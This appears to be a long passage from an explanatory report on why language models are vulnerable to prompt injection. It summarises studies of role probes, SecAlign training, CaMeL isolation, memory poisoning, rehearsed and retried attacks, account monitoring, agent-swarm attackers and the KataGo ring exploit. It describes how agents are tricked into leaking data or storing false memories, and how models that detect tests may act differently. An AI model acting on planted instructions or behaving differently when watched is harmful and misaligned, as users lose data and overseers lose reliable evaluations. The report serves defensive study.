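Tests on newer models provide some support. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of detecting attacks from the internal states of Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each method's score was how often it would rank a randomly chosen attack above a harmless prompt, so guessing would score 50%. An adapted version of the role probe scored 82% on Qwen and 80% on Gemma for successful attacks, but 63% and 76% for failed ones. Successful attacks therefore looked more like trusted text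 inside the model than failed ones did. The best signal of a successful attack was how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's instruction, which scored 95% and 89%.

A model can also fail without mistaking who is speaking. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of the small model Qwen3-8B in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps where an agent had encountered an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

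### Training models to keep the roles apart

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks with a clear rule, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, tested them on its current version and revised them. GPT-5 Mini earned a reward when a program confirmed that its reply followed the rule.

They then paid 127 people to attack the model before and after this training. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after, even though they made more attempts on the trained model (52 per task, up from 33). Adding a second model to check the replies reduced their success rate to 7.1%. Most of these attacks involved a conflict between a user and higher-ranking text, so the results are weaker evidence about hostile emails. After the training, the model resisted 100% of an internal set of prompt injections,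 up from 44%, but on a public test it resisted 91%, up from 88%.

The training had little effect on science and maths scores but made the model slightly worse at conversation. Its chat answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The losses were larger when Guo and colleagues left out examples of harmless requests that looked forbidden. The model became slightly more robust, but its helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

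SecAlign is a training method aimed specifically at injections. Each training example contains a trusted request, some data and an unrelated instruction inserted into the data. The model sees two answers, one to the trusted request (*y*<sub>w</sub>) and one to the inserted instruction (*y*<sub>l</sub>), and training makes it prefer the first. The quantity that training tries to reduce is:

*L* = −log σ(β log [π(*y*<sub>w</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>)] − β log [π(*y*<sub>l</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>)])

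Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π<sub>0</sub> is that probability before training, and β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect *L*. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so *L* is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of the wrong one, *L* falls to 0.22.

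*SecAlign* (2024) reported that this cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8% without making the model less useful. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reported a serious drawback on larger models and more realistic tasks. The original method nearly always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model sometimes returned nothing.

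Their main correction was to put about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning. They also used the model's own answers as training examples, which both of the trained versions below share:

| Llama 3.3 70B | Untrained | Inserted at the end | Inserted at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Web navigation tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
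| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

The corrected version kept almost all of the model's usefulness and most of the protection. But the tests used fixed attacks, and the same defence failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search.

Another approach is to mark every token of untrusted text, not just the beginning and end of the passage. A 2024 proposal by Tong Wu and others, which Guo and colleagues cite, adds a learned signal for the role to each token's internal representation. Every token of a stranger's email would then be labeled, which should make it harder for the email's style to override the label. The model would still have to learn to give that signal priority, so this approach isn't guaranteed to work either. Ye and colleagues' probes could help test whether the model distinguishes the roles.

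### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, defends against injections without relying on the model to recognise them. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns the information the program needs. The system records where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before taking an action.

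In the inbox example, the program would fetch the emails, have the second model summarise them and show the result to the user. The hostile line might distort the summary, but it could not add a step that forwards the invoice. Like any plan fixed in advance, this one works less well when the right action depends on the content of the emails.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, measured that cost in 90 simulated office, software and marketplace tasks. Their attacks corrupted a decision that the agent already had to make. In one task, the user asks the agent to settle a refund using the order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims that the authorised amount is $1,074.99. These are averages over five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5:

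| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request) | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT isolator (removes suspected injections) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent (restricts tool calls) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS (requires evidence for actions) | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

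CaMeL gave by far the best protection but completed only about one task in eight. Some of that protection must come from completing so few tasks, since an agent that rarely pays refunds has few chances to pay the wrong one. The tasks were unusually hard for CaMeL because many of them depended on values, such as the refund amount, that the agent had to get from material it read along the way. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their own security rules for CaMeL on these tasks, and different rules might have let it complete more of them. The drop in completed tasks should be much smaller for jobs whose steps are clear from the request, such as summarising an inbox.

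The refund example also shows why separating instructions from data would not be enough, since the buyer's false claim contains no instruction. Without a defence, false claims about the current facts succeeded 18.6% of the time, compared with 15.0% for attacks that stated the desired outcome directly. DRIFT's isolator reduced the success rate of direct attacks to 2.4%, but false claims still succeeded 12.1% of the time. To resist the buyer's claim, an agent has to treat the buyer as having no authority to set the refund. A human clerk might also get this wrong, but Zhang and colleagues did not give the tasks to people.

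### Why the National Cyber Security Centre expects the weakness to remain

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but probably never remove it, and should plan for that. He compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. He argues that language models offer no such separation because underneath "there is only ever 'next token'".

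He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. Filters and training make this less likely, but he advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. For example, he recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't forward invoices. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

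The probes show that models learn some distinction between roles, so it is an overstatement to say they make none. But an attacker can imitate the cues behind that distinction, which supports his practical conclusion. He says there is "a good chance" nobody will find a complete fix, but he doesn't claim to have proved that one is impossible. Companies accept a similar limit with people. They can't train staff never to believe a forged invoice, so they require a second signature on large payments.

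### Patterns that mean nothing to people

Confusion about who is speaking doesn't easily explain why meaningless strings can trick models, because such strings don't sound like a user or a developer. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found sequences of apparently random words and symbols that made models comply with harmful requests. Some sequences found on open models also worked on commercial ones.

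One possible explanation comes from research on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that image classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the right answer but that people don't notice. Take a classifier that separates cats from dogs, with the label *y* equal to 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature *f* is a number computed from the picture *x*. In simplified form, it is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

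*E*[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

Here *E* means the average over all pictures. The feature is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging small change, δ, to each picture:

*E*[min<sub>δ</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A *non-robust feature* passes the first test but fails the second. The shape of a cat's head would probably pass both, while a faint texture that is more common in cat photographs might pass only the first. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use the texture too, so an attacker can change its answer with an alteration people barely see.

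To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered pictures so that a network misjudged them, then relabelled them to match the mistake. For example, a picture of a dog that the network took for a cat was labelled "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, yet a new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must have contained patterns that are typical of real cats, even though people couldn't see a cat.

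The experiment is good evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks use them, but it doesn't show that they cause every adversarial example. In a published response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network, but from which a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Such alterations also affect people, as the experiments with altered images showed, but much less.

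Non-robust features are a plausible but unproven explanation for why meaningless strings trick language models. The definition doesn't transfer neatly from images to text, because an attacker can change a pixel's colour slightly but has to replace a token with a different one. Zou and colleagues' strings could also work for another reason, such as pushing the model into a state that was rare in training.

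The defences provide the clearest evidence that language models pick up cues of this kind. In SecAlign's training examples, the last instruction was almost always the hostile one, so the model relied on position, which no person would take as a sign of bad intent. Reasoning style is a similar cue, since it reliably identifies the model's own reasoning until an attacker copies it. Chen and colleagues could correct the reliance on position because it produced blank replies that were easy to notice, but a cue that does no harm in ordinary use may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

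## What the attacker can do to a model but not to a person

Attackers find hidden cues like these by experimenting, which is much easier on a model than on a person. Steve Newman, who co-created the program that became Google Docs, made an early version of this argument in a 2024 blog post, *Why Are LLMs So Gullible?* He pointed out that attackers can practise on a model as often as they like, and that a trick that works on one copy works on the others. These advantages come from the model's situation, and a person with good judgment might do just as badly in the same position.

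### Retries, rehearsal and copies

A swindler who fails to fool a chatbot can open a new conversation and try again, normally without the chatbot having any record of the first attempt. A second try is usually harder with a shop assistant, who remembers the swindler's face and story.

An invented example shows how much remembering failed attempts protects a target. Suppose a trick has a 5% chance of working on the first try. If the target forgets every failure, the chance stays at 5%, and the probability of at least one success in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If each failure instead halves the chance that the next try works, the probability of at least one success levels off at about 9.7%, however long the attacker continues. Even if each failure lowers the next chance by only a tenth, that probability levels off at about 40%.

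People remember earlier attempts to trick them, so a fraudster may approach a hundred different people instead of trying the same person a hundred times. This doesn't help a fraudster who wants one particular person's savings. But if a company's inbox is handled by an agent that forgets earlier attempts, an attacker can send all hundred there.

Attackers can also practise where the target's owner can't see them, by renting access to the same model or downloading an open one. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used rehearsal to plant false facts about users in assistants' long-term memory. One model wrote an instruction to hide in a document, and another reviewed the failures and suggested changes. The researchers then picked the version that worked best on assistants the search had not used. For comparison, they tried a simpler trick from earlier research, a fake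 user review at the end of the document. These are the shares of false preferences and beliefs that each model stored:

| Model | Fake review | Rehearsed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% |

Anyone who tested GPT-5.5 with only the fake review would have thought it nearly immune. The researchers also took rehearsed attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the public websites, where 24 of 25 worked on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. Because every attack had already succeeded once, these figures measure how often a successful laboratory attack also works on the real product, not how often attacks work overall.

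Two copies of a model may not be equally vulnerable if their scaffolds, the software around the model, differ. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when they ran it in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. So an attacker does best by rehearsing on a system close to the target's whole set-up, which is easy for a public chatbot and harder for a company's private agent.

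### The forgetful clerk

Imagine a bank clerk who is ordinary and competent but forgets every encounter as soon as it ends. A swindler can try to trick the clerk a thousand times, remembering which documents the clerk asks for and which manager's name gets a nod. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the swindler would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and learning from earlier attempts would raise those odds. The clerk would look very gullible, even though only the clerk's memory is impaired.

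Success after many tries is therefore weak evidence that a model has worse judgment than a person. The evidence is somewhat stronger when the attack takes few tries. Nasr and colleagues' search typically needed only 13 queries to beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most clerks would probably resist more than 13 attempts.

Forgetting can't explain why a crude trick works the first time. A clerk who forgot each attempt would still refuse every demand to disregard instructions and empty the drawer. But DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 79% of the false memories when it read a fake review that the search had not tuned. With that review as the baseline, the attacker's rehearsal accounts for nearly all of the GPT models' failures in that experiment and less than a fifth of DeepSeek's. This division is approximate because the fake review had itself worked in earlier research. Nobody checked whether human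 assistants would copy such a claim into a client's file.

### An invented world

A bank clerk can look around the bank to check a story, but an attacker who controls a chatbot's input can invent the employer, the emergency and everything that led up to it. The hackers who told Claude they were running defensive security tests needed only text, while the teams behind the "big store" cons needed premises and actors to stage a false setting for a victim.

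A clerk who doubts a request can phone head office, ask for identification or tell the customer to come back tomorrow. Schneier and Raghavan, writing on Schneier on Security, imagine a drive-through worker who is unsure about handing over the money and asks the boss, whereas a model "will just make the call". Many agents' scaffolds give them nobody to ask. Waiting would also do little for them unless the scaffold used the time to fetch new information.

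A model may also be unable to tell whether it is being tested or used for real. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than that company's older ones.

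These scores probably overstate how well a model would recognize a test while working on a task. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether each transcript was a test, and they chose the questions that got the best results from each model. Some of the models' judgments also relied on a misleading cue. In a separate experiment, all six models judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use, whichever company had made the judging model.

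An attacker can exploit this uncertainty by claiming that a real situation is an exercise, as attackers did with the simulation template in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. A model that believes nothing is at stake has less reason to refuse. People may reason the same way, as Milgram's volunteers may have if they suspected the shocks were fake.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in use, which would make measured attack success rates too low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

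### Remembering earlier attacks

If forgetting makes models easier to attack, a memory of earlier attacks should protect them. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested this on two agent scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenClaw, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another agent sent them a request to install a program that would secretly send out private data. These are the shares of runs in which the model did not refuse, from 80 runs per condition:

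| What the agent's memory held | Did not refuse |
|---|---|
| No record of the attack | 40.0% |
| A record of the attack failing | 6.2% |
| A record of the attack succeeding | 81.2% |
| Both records (two orders) | 41.2% and 43.8% |

A record that the attack had failed cut its success rate by more than a factor of six, compared with a halving in the invented example. But a record that it had succeeded raised the rate just as strongly. Suppose an agent meets this attack twice and correctly records the first result. Its chance of giving way at least once falls from 64% without memory to about 44% with it. But if the attack works the first time, it has an 81% chance of working again, so the average number of successes over the two attempts falls only from 0.80 to 0.76.

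People who lose money to a trick usually find out and become warier. An agent that records the same episode as a completed task may learn to repeat what it did. Its memory is therefore useful only if someone discovers the attack and corrects the record.

Han tested only one model, planted the records in advance and used the same attack throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether remembering one trick protects against a different one. Han concludes that memory matters more than labels warning that a message is untrusted, but this depends on which memories are compared. The strongest label lowered the rate by 56 to 61 percentage points compared with no label. Replacing a record of success with one of failure lowered it by 75 points, but adding a record of failure to an empty memory lowered it by only 34.

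### False memories

Persistent memory can also let a hostile instruction survive after the agent has closed the document that contained it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that stores this claim as the user's preference might leak every invoice from then on, whereas an agent without memory might leak only one.

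In one experiment, researchers added a hostile instruction to something an agent read during the first of a series of tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five memory systems. After the researchers had tried out the wording in a separate environment, the agent stored at least part of the instruction in 77% to 100% of runs, depending on the memory system. It acted on the instruction in at least one later task in 30% to 71% of runs.

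With all five systems, the rehearsed instruction worked more often on later tasks than on the task where the agent first read it. With Letta, for example, it worked on 25.8% of first tasks and 46.3% of later ones. An agent can therefore ignore a stranger's instruction at first and still obey it later, when it comes back as one of the agent's own notes. One probable reason is that the scaffold places retrieved memories next to the user's request, where they look more trustworthy than a web page or an email. The rehearsal also targeted later tasks specifically, and the unrehearsed wording worked better on the first task.

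Agents sometimes spread the false memory themselves by acting on it and recording what they had done. They later retrieved that record along with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make the instruction look like an established practice. This resembles Han's result, in which a record of success made the model more likely to comply again.

Harmless material already in an agent's memory gives some protection. When the agents started with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the hostile instruction affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. But with a system called Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an older experiment on GPT-4o-mini, in which correct memories on the same subject cut the success rate for planting false ones from 100% to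 25%.

False memories mostly do harm when the user asks about something related. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the full attack, from planting the memory to using it, succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of unrelated ones. For agents carrying out related tasks, the range was 3% to 66%. The 3% must be Claude Sonnet 4.6's, since it stored only 6.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions. When it did store and later retrieve one, it acted on it 60% of the time, so its protection came mainly from storing so few.

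Some other evidence is weaker than it looks. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports that agents stored a planted rule in all 2,520 attack runs and could still recall it after two harmless sessions. But in 1,480 of those runs, the agent searched the poisoned documents again in the meantime. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system could prevent by removing duplicates.

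These attacks are hard to spot because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, no single session contains evidence of both the planting of a false memory and its use. Warnings can stop a model from storing many false memories in the first place. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests on preferences and beliefs, an automatically refined warning cut the storage rate to 6.2% or less on all six models. When the attack was adapted to the warning, the rate rose to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6 but stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

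Storing less would also help, but it would make agents worse at long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving memories freely improves performance on these tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

### Watching accounts and patching attacks

A bank can lock a card after three wrong PINs. A company that provides a model could similarly block users after repeated attacks if it could tell which requests came from the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split a harmful task into requests that each looked innocent, sent them from accounts that the provider could not connect, and combined the answers elsewhere.

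Sun and colleagues proved that monitoring can work against an attacker who never retries, if legitimate users keep recognisable accounts and attackers use new ones. The protection disappears once attackers can retry and learn from what the provider blocks. In experiments, attackers who learned from blocks succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who stuck to a fixed approach. All ten defences tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked more than 1% of the legitimate requests that resembled those in the attacks. *TwinGate* (2026) proposes judging each request against all earlier traffic, without relying on accounts, but Sun and colleagues also tested a version of this idea.

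Their attackers were collecting forbidden information, not tricking an agent, but a limit on failed attempts has the same weakness. It protects an agent only if new identities are difficult or expensive to get. Someone who attacks through email doesn't need an account with the provider, and practicing on a downloaded model leaves no record for the provider to find.

The similarity between copies also helps the defender, because one discovered attack can lead to an update that protects every copy. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested how quickly such updates could work against jailbreaks. Given one example of each type of attack, the best methods cut the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold. One of these methods retrained a separate filter, and another searched the text for patterns typical of the attacks. The pattern search lost more of its effect than the filter did when attackers used variants.

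A 15-fold cut would lower the 5% chance in the invented example to about 0.33%. The chance that at least one of a hundred independent tries succeeds would then fall from 99.4% to 28%. This assumes that the provider has seen the attack and that the attacker has no new one. A provider also can't force an update on people who have already downloaded an open model.

### Asking a person

An agent could also ask someone, as the drive-through worker does. No known published study has measured how much this lowers attacks' success rate. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' study using deceptive websites, in which Operator sometimes stopped to ask the user, and people supervising it avoided more tricks than people working alone.

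A fixed rule about when to ask for approval may be safer than leaving the choice to the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, though they can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw. If the scaffold holds every payment to a new account until a person approves it, an attacker can't talk the model out of asking. This delays payments, and a person who has to approve hundreds of routine ones may stop reading them. The person also needs to see the original message and have another way to check it, because if the agent passes on only the attacker's story, the person has to judge from the same false information.

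## Whether more capable models are harder to trick

Holding payments for approval limits the damage a trick can do, but it doesn't make an agent harder to trick. Newer models do resist tricks better on some tests, which may be a by-product of greater capability or the result of training against particular kinds of attack. Resistance that came with general capability would be more likely to carry over to tricks nobody has tried yet than resistance from such training.

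### Results for the newest models

Gray Swan has built a newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. People wrote the attacks during a competition in early 2026, trying to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on many models. The results below come from Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, except the Fable 5 result, which comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

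| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Newer models aren't always harder to trick. Opus 5 did better than its predecessor, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, did about as well as GPT-5.5.

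The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is less certain than the difference between the companies' models. The success rate for a single attack attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, or from roughly six successes to two if each attack ran once. On the same assumption, the 3.1% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 35 successes. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards, so the test conditions don't explain Claude's lead.

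The gains from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 were larger on coding tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which are separate checks that flag anything in a tool's output that looks like a planted instruction.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
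|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no reasoning | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, reasoning | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, reasoning | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Even so, an attacker with 200 attempts broke about a third of the scenarios when Opus 5 was reasoning and had no probes. Shade, the attacker Anthropic used, had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. It would probably have done better if it had practised against Opus 5 itself.

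Sonnet is a smaller class of Claude model than Opus. Sonnet 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 on these coding tasks but worse on the 28 scenarios. Anthropic had already reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Its smaller models are improving too, so raw capability is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement.

Comparisons between companies need care when they rely on Shade. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model called Beam, warns that Shade's injection attacker was trained against Claude models. Attacks fitted to Claude will tend to make other models look safer than they are. Only a small share of the attempts on Beam succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one worked. Claude may also have benefited if Anthropic used what it learned from earlier rounds of Gray Swan's attacks to train later models.

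External safeguards made the biggest difference in web browsing. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent never succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic's Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode combines the probes with a second check that blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The zero rate is therefore a result for the whole product and is little evidence of how gullible the model is.

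VentureBeat gives a rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 in the browser before safeguards. That figure and the 3.7% may count different things, so they don't establish that the rate fell that much in one generation. Thirty-one percent is almost exactly 40 of 129 scenarios, while neither 3.7% nor 0.93% corresponds to a whole number of scenarios, so those two are probably shares of attempts.

Other companies have published less. In VentureBeat's comparison of models up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, OpenAI in one and Google in none. OpenAI has since published results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few attacks succeeded when the user typed them into the chat, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools or outside content.

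### Capability is a poor guide

Across a wider range of models, the more capable ones are not steadily harder to trick. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a website, and planted hostile instructions in the files and messages the models would read while working. Over 26,220 runs without defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average.

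Several newer or larger models did worse than older or smaller ones. GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of runs, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did so in 8.4%. The rate rose from 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 41.9% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model resisted better, but among the Qwen models, the smallest did best. That Qwen model was also from a newer generation, so its size may not be the reason.

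GPT-5.4 seems harder to trick than GPT-5, though the size of the improvement depends on the scoring method. The attack success rate fell from 26.3% to 12.6% when a language model judged the runs, but only from 25.8% to 19.6% when programs checked for concrete traces of the attack, such as a stolen file.

Competence may explain part of this pattern, as it did with the larger Qwen models on deceptive web pages. Without an attack, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 92.5% of its tasks and its predecessor 67.5%, so the newer model may have reached more of the planted text. Models that took more steps per task were also tricked more often. But the same model's longer runs were no more vulnerable than its shorter ones, which counts against this explanation.

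The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. This suggests that more capable models are slightly harder to trick, but the correlation is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena also found only a weak link between capability and robustness.

INFUSE doesn't establish whether the newest models are harder to trick. The most recent ones it tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Nguyen and colleagues discount Sonnet's low rate of 3.2% because a spending limit cut its runs short. INFUSE's scaffold also let models act only by typing commands. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again.

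*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, an earlier paper by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues first published in 2024, reached a similar conclusion about model size. It compared models of different sizes, the largest about a thousand times bigger than the smallest. Size alone did not reliably protect the models, but it did help once the researchers trained them against attacks, because larger models needed fewer training examples and often coped better with new kinds of attack.

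Howe and colleagues also found that when the defender doubled the computing power used for this training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling their own. The attacker therefore had the advantage at the model sizes they tested. But the training became more effective as models grew, so they suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

### More time to think

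Extra reasoning once looked like a more promising defence than extra size. In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. With more reasoning, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks. But more reasoning didn't help with some harmful requests because they were ambiguous, and some attacks worked by making the model reason less or reason unproductively.

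Later that year, Tong Wu and colleagues found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that the benefit depended on keeping the reasoning hidden. Longer reasoning protected open models when only the final answer counted, but made them less secure when the attacker could also read the reasoning. A model that refuses to reveal a secret in its answer may still mention it while reasoning, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so.

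The newer results are mixed as well. Reasoning cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than half in Anthropic's coding test, but Opus 5 did slightly worse with reasoning than without it. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason for longer made it easier to trick on deceptive shopping pages. Reasoning helps when it leads the model to check where a request came from, but it can hurt when the model uses it to justify doing what the page suggests.

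### What happened in Go

The clearest case of a system that is far better than people at a task but still falls for a trick they would see through is KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

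It played poorly by ordinary standards, and amateurs could beat it. Its most effective method was to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surround that ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save, whereas a reasonably experienced human player would notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

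In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the ring attack. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, over several rounds. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so KataGo had learned to recognise examples of the trick without learning the general idea.

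A Go program should have been easier to defend than a language model, because the rules of Go are fixed and KataGo learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win. A language model has to handle any text. But the attacker could play KataGo as often as it liked, which nobody can do with a human champion. The Go research shows that superhuman skill can coexist with a simple blind spot. We can't tell from it how many such blind spots a human champion would have if an opponent could search for them as thoroughly.

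Language models may also have defences that KataGo lacked. A company can put a filter in front of a model or require approval for risky actions, while a Go program has to make every move itself.

### When the attackers improve too

More capable models also make better attackers. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by using several models as both attackers and defenders. They work at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models in the study.

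They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user asks for a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health app. An agent that refuses to steal a password may have recognised the theft without noticing that the instruction came from someone other than the user. Recording a heart rate looks innocent, so the agent can resist only by noticing that the user never asked for it.

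Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked together in eight teams. Each copy wrote an attack, saw how the defending model responded, and revised it, up to 20 times. The copies shared notes and could look up the best attacks found so far. An attack succeeded only if the agent used the right tool with nearly exactly the right details. These are the shares of scenarios in which the swarm found a working attack:

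| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
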